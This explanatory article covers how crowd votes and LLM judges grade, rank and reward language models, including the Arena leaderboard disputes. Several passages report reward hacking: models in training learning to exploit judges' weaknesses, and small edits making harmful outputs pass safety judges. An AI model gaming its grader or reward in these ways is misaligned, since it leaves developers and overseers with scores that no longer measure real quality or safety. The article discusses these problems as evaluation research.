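# Crowd Juries and LLM Judges in AI Evaluation and Training: How They Are Used and How Far Their Verdicts Can Be Trusted

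## What are crowd juries and LLM judges, and how do their verdicts become scores and rewards?

Much of what people ask of a language model has no single correct answer. A short program can check a sum or run code against its tests, but it cannot tell a good explanation of monetary policy from a poor one. To grade open-ended output in bulk, AI developers and the platforms that rank their models use crowd juries and large language model (LLM) judges. A crowd jury is a large group of people, usually unpaid users or paid annotators, whose votes a platform pools into a verdict. An LLM judge is a model that grades or compares outputs. Some LLM judges are general-purpose models prompted with the task, and others have had extra training, or fine-tuning, for grading. A model panel, which many papers call an LLM jury, is a group of LLM judges whose verdicts a developer combines.

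The verdicts rank models on public leaderboards, flag failures in products already in use, and serve as the reward when developers train new models. The same mistake can hardly matter in one of these roles but do serious damage in another.

### One question, three graders

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, lists the same point about the money supply three times in slightly different words. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA-13B, writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

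A crowd jury would judge these answers on a site such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can compare models for free. The visitor types a question and sees two answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Nobody tells the visitor what to look for. A single vote is weak evidence, so the jury's verdict on a model comes from thousands of votes by different people on different questions.

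Zheng and colleagues gave the conversation to an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked which answer was better. GPT-4 chose Vicuna's because it was "relevant and accurate", while the other answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples. The choice was sensible, and most readers would probably make it too. But the first of Vicuna's three examples is backwards. In it, interest rates on mortgages and car loans go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, whereas bond purchases normally push bond prices up and interest rates down. GPT-4 missed this error, so it was wrong to call the answer accurate.

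A reward model would score the two answers separately. It is trained on preferences to turn a prompt and one answer into a single number, with no explanation. It might give LLaMA's answer −0.4 and Vicuna's 1.3 (invented figures). *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, takes the answer with the higher score as the reward model's preference. Reward models and prompted judges are closely related. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats the reward model's number and the prompted judge's verdict as two estimates of the quality of an answer to a given prompt.

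### Verdict formats

The reward model's score is a pointwise verdict, which rates a single output. The Arena vote and GPT-4's choice are pairwise verdicts, which choose between two outputs. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that pairwise comparison suits crowds because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard and much easier to ask them which of two answers they prefer. Pairwise comparison also picks up small differences that two separate scores may miss. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for legal answers, cites a case in which attorneys ranked answers written at three quality levels, and pairwise comparison recovered the intended order better than rubric scores did.

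Pairwise grading scales poorly, though. Ten models form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, whereas pointwise grading needs only one pass per model. Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge model changed. In their tests, GPT-4's single scores and pairwise choices favored the same answer in 97% of the comparisons where neither gave a tie.

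A judge may also work with or without a reference answer to compare the output against. In a small test, GPT-4 graded pairs of candidate answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the candidate answers misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then adding that solution to the grading prompt as a reference, cut them to 3. The sample is tiny, but the drop is large, and the reference came from the same model that had made the mistakes.

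Where no reference answer exists, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common set-up. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, the judge marks it true or false for the answer at hand, and the score is the weighted sum of the criteria marked true, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

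$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{criterion } k \text{ is true}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A rubric for the bond question might give 2 points for three distinct examples and 3 points for a correct account of what happens to household loan rates, and subtract 1 point for repetition. Vicuna's answer earns 2 of the 5 possible points, a score of 0.4, and LLaMA's earns −1 point, a score of −0.2. If the judge overlooks the error about interest rates, as GPT-4 did, Vicuna's score rises to 1.

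### From votes to a leaderboard

Arena has to turn a heap of pairwise votes into one ranking. Counting each model's share of wins would be the obvious method, but it ignores the strength of the opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, notes. A model that had met only weak rivals would come out too high. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every competitor one number for strength, ξ, and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the chance of a win:

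$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A program estimates the models' strengths from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that would make those votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the program weights each vote to offset how often its pair came up. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard.

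For publication, platforms usually stretch the strengths onto the 400-point scale familiar from chess. With ratings *R* in place of ξ, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Suppose model *i* leads model *j* by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The predicted chance that *i* beats *j* is therefore 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. A lead of 400 points gives predicted odds of 10 to 1. In *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of data-science agents by human preference, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points, which gives predicted odds of about 2.15 to 1.

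Gaps near the top of a leaderboard are often much smaller than that. A 2026 version of Arena's text leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash at 1475. The formula implies that voters would prefer Claude's answer about 54% of the time. GLM's listed price was roughly half a percent of Claude's.

The statistical model also predicts results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the two 100-point gaps add up to 200, and A should beat C in 76% of votes. This works only if one number per model is enough to describe voters' preferences. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices, and the fit returns the closest match it can. Ratings are also purely relative. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so a score of 1500 is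 meaningful only in comparison with the other models' scores.

Arena's first leaderboard used Elo, the chess rating system, which has the same win formula but updates after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained why it had switched from Elo in a December post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Most language models, unlike chess players, stay fixed after release, and the group had the complete record of votes, so the order of the games should not matter. The new ratings were more stable and had better error margins.

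### Three uses of a verdict

Leaderboards compare models, and developers do the same in private when they choose between two versions of a product. Some noise in the verdicts is acceptable for this purpose because random mistakes average out over many prompts. A judge that is equally harsh on every model also leaves their order unchanged, but one that prefers a particular model's style can distort the order no matter how many prompts are used.

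Online grading means judging a deployed product's outputs as they are generated, for example to catch a customer-service bot inventing a refund policy. The judge is normally given one output and no reference answer, so it gives a pointwise verdict, and each verdict matters individually. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments that use LLM judges in their production evaluation pipelines.

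The last use is as a reward in training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. For maths and code, developers can get the score from an automatic check, and much of the recent progress in those fields depends on this. No such check exists for open-ended answers in medicine and most of science. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes the common substitute, an LLM judge that scores each answer against a rubric. The policy (the model being trained) then learns from that score.

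A widely used method for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt (eight in Zhang and colleagues' experiments), and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, then adjusts the policy to make answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, if the judge gives two answers a 1 and six a 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two higher-scoring answers get +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. If all eight score the same, the group provides no training signal. If the judge gave one of the two 1s to a bad answer by mistake, that answer gets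 the same +1.73 as the good one.

### How good is the judge?

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which they treat as correct. The labels can come from people, a stronger model or an automatic check. Zheng and colleagues collected labels from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote of three models stronger than the judges under test. A gold label for the bond question might be "Vicuna's answer is better" or, for the rubric criterion about loan rates, "false". Gold labels can still be wrong, and a judge that agrees with three other models may share their mistakes.

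Static accuracy is how often a judge matches the gold labels on a fixed test set, before anyone optimises against the judge. On a test set of 80 good and 20 bad answers, a judge that accepts all the good ones and 10 of the bad ones has a static accuracy of 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of bad answers it accepts as good, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. A stricter judge that rejects all the bad answers and 10 of the good ones also has a static accuracy of 90%, but its false-positive rate is zero. If used for training, the lenient judge would reward half of a policy's bad answers.

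Validity and reliability are terms from measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to measure things like intelligence or democracy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies them to LLM judges. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when the measurement is repeated. If GPT-4 picks Vicuna's answer on Monday and LLaMA's on Tuesday, with the same prompt, it is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues measure reliability by running the judge five times on each answer and criterion and counting how often the runs agree.

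A verdict is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Marks for accuracy that mostly followed polish and detail would not be valid, however consistent they were. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always picks the first answer, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't measure quality at all. More runs can average out random error, which hurts reliability, but they can't remove systematic error. Validity also depends on the purpose, so a judge that is valid for rating friendliness can be worthless for rating legal accuracy.

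### Where the judges came from

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have scored text automatically for decades, at first by counting the words an output shared with a human reference. Around 2016, some began using these metrics as training rewards. According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), models then learned to write clumsy text full of words that matched the reference, an early case of reward hacking. Reward hacking happens when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Metrics that compared meaning rather than words reduced the problem.

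Reward models began separately. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained systems for games and simulated robots on human preferences, and in 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed dedicated reward models as a general way to capture what people want. OpenAI applied the idea to summarisation in 2020 and to instruction-following in 2022. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry formula, which here assigns a strength to each answer instead of to a whole model. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback with preferences from a language model, which they called AI feedback.

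Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are nearly the same thing, models that take in text and output a score, but that the people building them rarely read each other's work. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total. This count is rough because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, but Gehrmann also gives a concrete example of the problem. A reward-model benchmark paper had called for more sophisticated methods to judge difficult translations, but nobody had tried the existing translation metrics on the benchmark. CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. It therefore belonged in the comparison, even though it did far worse than GPT-4o on Chinese-to-English translations,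 59% against 77%.

Crowd juries and LLM judges took their current form in 2023. LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena that spring, and its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes from the first week. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Arena has since become a company. The same circle of researchers created MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including roleplay and maths. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their human graders on 85% of the comparisons in which neither declared a tie, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, and these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

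## Why do AI labs and platforms rely on model judges?

Most paid work produces something that a short program can't grade. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of workplace tasks, covers 44 occupations and has models work with design files, slide decks, spreadsheets and customer-support conversations, sometimes with dozens of reference files for a single task. Experts grade the results on structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness. A single training run on such work can require a million verdicts. Qualified people could provide them, but they work slowly and charge professional rates, while model judges (both LLM judges and reward models) return verdicts in seconds, often for less than a cent each.

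Besides being fast and cheap, model judges can regrade everything overnight when a developer changes the rubric. They can also take over work that harms the people who do it, such as sorting violent or abusive text. Even critics of LLM judges, such as Chehbouni and colleagues, acknowledge this benefit.

### The cost of grading one training run

OpenAI's service for training a model against a customer's own grader gives a realistic size for a training run. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, a training file can hold up to 50,000 examples, and the platform samples several answers to each. With eight answers per prompt, the group size that Zhang and colleagues used, one pass through a full file produces 400,000 answers, and three passes produce 1.2 million.

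Providers charge by the token, which is a word fragment. Norman and colleagues list the April 2026 input prices of 21 judges, which range from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens. The table compares the cost of using three of these judges with the cost of using people, assuming that the prompt, answer and rubric total 2,000 tokens. The human times and wages are also assumptions.

| Grader | Price or wage | Cost per verdict | Cost of 1.2 million verdicts |
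|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 per million tokens | $0.0003 | $360 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 per million tokens | $0.0015 | $1,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 per million tokens | $0.01 | $12,000 |
| Crowd annotator | 3 minutes at $15 an hour | $0.75 | $900,000 |
| Domain expert | 15 minutes at $100 an hour | $25 | $30 million |

The model prices exclude the judge's output, which adds little if the judge writes only a verdict. If Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning each time, at its output price of $25 per million tokens, the bill would rise by $15,000. Checking ten rubric criteria in ten separate calls would multiply the bill by about ten. Even then, the total would be far less than the bill for experts.

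The annotators in this example would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years, and the experts would need 150 years. A thousand annotators working in parallel could finish in 60 hours each, but they would have to be on call, because in reinforcement learning each batch of answers comes from a policy that the previous batch has changed. Nobody can collect all the answers first and send them out for grading, so the hardware would sit idle while people read each batch.

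This comparison overstates the savings from model judges, because a developer without one wouldn't need people to give all 1.2 million verdicts. The developer could pay once for 50,000 human comparisons, about $37,500 at the crowd rate above, and train a reward model on them to score everything else. An LLM judge mostly saves the cost of collecting those comparisons, and of collecting new ones when the policy starts to produce answers unlike any the annotators saw. With experts, the same 50,000 comparisons would cost $1.25 million, so the saving is greatest where expertise is scarce.

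Online grading has no such shortcut. If a product has a million conversations a day, people spending three minutes on each would need 50,000 hours to read one day's conversations. An LLM judge could read them all for $300 at the lowest price in the table.

A cheap judge may be good enough for comparing everyday chat answers but a poor choice for checking hard reasoning. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-oss 120B matched the human verdict in 83.3% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.6, at 33 times the price, in 84.8%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, GPT-oss scored 85.4% and Opus 95.6%. GPT-4o-mini, which costs the same as GPT-oss, scored only 67.6%.

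### Grader tools for customers

OpenAI has sold model judges under the name "graders". Its guide *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (May 2025) introduced developers to their use in training. The simplest graders are programs that check whether an answer contains the right string. For more complex answers, OpenAI's *Graders* documentation recommends using another language model, which returns a score and its step-by-step reasoning.

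A worked example in the fine-tuning guide combines a string check with a model judge. The model answers questions about the security policy of a fictional company, Copernicus, with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check on the label supplies half the reward, and GPT-4o supplies the other half by scoring the explanation from 0 to 1 against the policy and a reference answer. One question asks whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't cover this, so the right label is "needs review". A model that answers "yes" and makes the same claim in its explanation gets 0 for the label and 0.5 for the explanation, a reward of 0.25. A model that picks the right label and notes the gap in the policy gets a reward of 1.

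OpenAI's advice to customers is more cautious than the sales pitch for LLM judges. It recommends training a model on a judge's scores only for tasks on which qualified experts, working separately, reach the same answer. That excludes much of the open-ended work for which developers want judges. OpenAI also tells developers to test the judge on answers that experts have already graded, and warns that a model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. To detect this, it suggests comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores, since a model that has exploited the judge will get high scores from the judge and low scores from the experts.

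OpenAI is now closing these tools. It announced the closure of its evaluation platform on June 3, 2026, and the shutdown is scheduled for November 30, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI directs users to Promptfoo, a separate evaluation tool. The fine-tuning service no longer accepts new users. Existing customers have until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft still documents the same method in its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. The closures affect what customers can buy and don't show that OpenAI has stopped using model judges itself.

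### Benchmarks with a model as examiner

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, uses an LLM judge to grade answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation with positive and negative points, such as credit for advising emergency care when symptoms call for it. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. This division of labor is sensible because doctors decide once what a good answer contains, and the model applies their decisions to every new answer.

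HealthBench tested its judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions on whether answers met a set of shared criteria with those of physicians. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.71, on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. It did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. The judge was therefore about as good as one doctor at predicting what other doctors would decide, which is useful but leaves many verdicts in dispute.

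GDPval's main results come from human experts, who compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which and choose the better one. Because this is slow, OpenAI also trained an experimental automated grader to predict the experts' choices. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The five-point gap sounds small, and a little algebra shows how much it could hide. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, there are no ties, and graders make their mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability *p* and the automated grader with probability *q*, then

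$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.66$$

The first equation gives *p* ≈ 0.82 and the second *q* ≈ 0.75. On these assumptions, the grader is wrong in about a quarter of comparisons and an expert in less than a fifth. The assumptions simplify real comparisons, where some of the experts' disagreement must be legitimate difference in taste. Still, a grader that agrees with experts almost as often as they agree with each other can make noticeably more mistakes than an expert does.

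*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an undated note on these results, reports that the grader agreed with experts most often on output from weaker models, which is easy to tell from professional work. The grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on output from capable OpenAI models, which a developer at OpenAI would most want to compare.

### Judges inside the labs' training

The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the most about their training. Three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, use automatic checks where they have them and LLM judges for the rest. According to its V3.2 report from December 2025, DeepSeek uses automatic rules to reward reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model to score answers to general tasks against a rubric specific to each prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 report, from early 2026, says the company extended LLM judges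 from chat to coding and search agents, where they score qualities that the automatic checks miss, and uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. Zhipu combines rules, trained reward models and LLM judges, according to its GLM-5 report, also from early 2026.

Anthropic has used AI feedback since 2022, when Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model estimates which of two answers to a prompt better fits a written principle, for instance that the answer should be as harmless as possible. Those estimates become training data for a reward model. In the original experiments, the AI supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness, and people supplied those on helpfulness. Anthropic still uses the method in some form. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to generate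 training data, including rankings of possible responses.

Anthropic also relies on its models' judgment to measure itself. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. It depends mostly on the meaning of "leads", which Campbell (2026) put in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Someone has to define the difference between leading a project and doing much of the work, and someone has to apply that definition. Nobody could read all the work of a large lab, so a model judge may be the only practical way to get such a number.

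A steady bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend, as long as the judge and its instructions stayed the same. Independent checking is hard, even for evaluators with extensive access, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The 26% is best treated as a company's estimate about itself, made using a judge whose error rate outsiders do not know.

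### The four assumptions behind the practice

The usual justification for relying on model judges is still a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The result held up when Norman and colleagues ran the same benchmark with 21 judges in 2026 and found raw agreement of 79% to 85%. But the benchmark covers everyday chat questions, and labs now use judges for medicine, research and the training of agents.

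In an August 2025 position paper, Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed frequently cited papers on LLM judges and identified four recurring assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. Their reading was qualitative, so it cannot show how many researchers hold each assumption. Current practice supports some of these assumptions much more than others.

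Researchers usually defend using an LLM judge in place of people by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, and it works only if the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they often are. Their main example is SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, and their instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences. Later researchers compared LLM judges with those ratings but gave the judges different instructions. One prompt used three levels and its own definition of fluency, another told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech, and a third gave no definition. A high correlation is hard to interpret when the judge and the annotators were answering different questions.

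The objection is fair, but it also applies to human grading, because returning to human raters will not help if researchers collect their ratings badly. HealthBench and GDPval avoid some of these faults by recruiting experts in the field and reporting how well they agree with each other. Their results support a modest version of the assumption, that a model judge can replace one additional expert opinion on the kinds of task where it has been tested.

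**Capability.** A common argument is that a model able to do a task should be able to recognise when others do it well, and that checking is easier than doing. Chehbouni and colleagues reply that a model that is weak at a task will also be weak at judging it. Zheng and colleagues' maths test suggests that even a capable model can judge badly, since GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research in which judges followed their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, or let fluency affect their scores for relevance. A judge's written explanation is weak evidence that it avoided these errors, because studies have checked whether such explanations are coherent, but rarely whether they reflect how the model reached its verdict.

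Some of this evidence is dated, since much of it comes from models of 2023 and 2024. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the strongest judges picked the correct answer on JudgeBench about 96% of the time and the weakest 65%, so the claim that "LLMs are capable evaluators" holds for only some models. The critique's evidence on deliberate manipulation is more troubling. In one study that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to pass as many as 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology could be enough. High accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect a judge against such manipulation, and a policy in training will produce many unusual answers.

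**Scale.** Models can produce millions of verdicts, but Chehbouni and colleagues question how far those verdicts can be trusted when related models write the training data, supply the reward and grade the final test. They describe preference leakage, in which a judge favors a model because that model learned from data written by the judge or a closely related model. Using their own models as judges exposes developers such as Moonshot and Anthropic to this risk. Collecting more verdicts does not remove it, because 1.2 million verdicts from one LLM judge all share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand annotators have different ones, some of which cancel out. A judge that misses the error about interest rates in one answer on bond purchases will probably miss it in most of the others, and training will then spread the error.

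Chehbouni and colleagues also suspect that cheap feedback has made researchers less ambitious. Some researchers had argued that alignment training mainly changes a model's style, since most of its knowledge comes from earlier training. Chehbouni and colleagues think this argument should have prompted more work on safety methods, but instead it encouraged the belief that human feedback was no longer necessary. The paper offers little direct evidence for this claim about researchers' motives, and labs have other reasons to use AI feedback, as the cost table shows.

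Critics largely concede that LLM judges are generally cheaper than people, although some benchmarks that use them are expensive. They compare the enthusiasm for LLM judges to earlier enthusiasm for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that researchers praised as cheap and scalable. Data quality on the platform later declined despite attention checks and screening, and its very low pay drew criticism. With LLM judges, they argue, there are harms that developers don't pay for: annotators lose income, data centers use more energy and water, and groups against whom a judge is biased get worse treatment.

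A model judge is a bargain only if someone has checked that it works for the task at hand, and the developer has to pay for that check. OpenAI advises doing it with expert grades. At the rates assumed earlier, 1,000 expert grades would cost $25,000, about twice as much as all 1.2 million verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6.

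## What do crowd votes measure once developers optimise for them?

A vote records which answer a person preferred when they voted. Millions of votes are useful evidence about which models people like, but developers also optimise for them. They test several versions of a model on voters before choosing one to release, train on questions from voting sites, and sometimes use customers' clicks as a reward. In spring 2025, a dispute over Arena's leaderboard and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days showed what can go wrong.

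### Arena's growth into a business

Arena started as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and became a company in April 2025, by which time it had collected about 3 million votes. It was called LMArena until January 2026. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users.

Some of the newer votes come from people who did not set out to compare models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models since March 2026. These votes showed two new biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates the size of both effects and removes them from the ratings. It also discards many repeated prompts, conversations in which the user tries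 to find out a model's name, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

Arena earns its revenue by selling detailed performance analyses to AI labs and other companies through AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue is less predictable than subscription income. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

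Arena therefore sells its services to the labs it ranks. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that it competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply human feedback for training. Arena earns money from labs that want to do better with its voters, though this doesn't mean that a lab can buy a higher place. Outsiders need data to check the rankings, and Arena now promises less of it. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, commits only to releasing a fraction of the data the platform collects.

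### Private tests and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues), the main critique of Arena, predates the paid service and was presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. They combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

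Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, and published a score only if the model became public. To find out which developers were running these tests, the researchers scraped 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' replies about their identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

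Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. Each battle sends the developer a real user's question, so developers whose models appear more often get more data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

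This data is useful partly because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, respectively. The Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of question but did not improve its general knowledge, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the score slipped from 66.5% without Arena data to 65.9% with the most.

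GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. The researchers point out that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena does, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models that weren't trained for this experiment, and it could weaken for a model trained on Arena data.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

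Private testing can raise a rating even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model under different code names, and the model's true rating is 1400. Each copy meets different opponents and voters, so some score above 1400 and some below. If the developer publishes only the best score, the published rating will almost certainly be too high.

The size of the error depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with known ratings, the standard error of a rating based on *n* votes is roughly

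$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,000 votes, Arena's current minimum, the standard error is 11 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best of the ten copies would score about 1417. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Copies tested | Expected best score with 1,000 votes each | Expected best score with 3,000 votes each |
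|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1400 | 1400 |
| 2 | 1406 | 1404 |
| 10 | 1417 | 1410 |
| 27 | 1422 | 1413 |
| 50 | 1425 | 1414 |

A gain of 10 or 20 points barely changes how often a model wins head-to-head votes, but it can move the model several places up a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

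In practice, developers test variants that differ. Suppose ten variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement still has an error of about 10. The best measured score will be about 34 points above the average variant. Roughly 7 of those points are luck and would disappear with fresh votes. The other 27 are a real advantage with Arena's voters and would remain however many votes were collected. The developer has found the variant that voters like best, but they may prefer it because its answers are more correct, or only because they are more appealing.

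### Llama 4 Maverick

Optimising for crowd votes became a public dispute when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Arena, a version customised to appeal to human voters. The Maverick model that people could download was different, so anyone who chose it because of its Arena score was relying on another model's result.

In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and update its policies.

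The customized model's score may have accurately reflected what voters liked. LMArena didn't say that the votes were fake or that Meta had tampered with them. The score was misleading because Meta had attached it to a different product and readers took it as a sign of general ability.

### Arena's reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Arena answered the critique point by point, and some of its objections hold up well. It called the claimed boost of 100 points or more an artifact, because the researchers had simulated it using a spread between variants that they chose themselves. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. Arena added that this error shrinks towards zero as new votes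 arrive, which is correct for gains that come from luck. It argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This argument holds only if the model voters like best is the best model, which the critics dispute.

Arena replied that the difference between the two identical Aya models' scores is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. The researchers would agree, but their complaint was that a developer could choose which of the noisy scores to publish.

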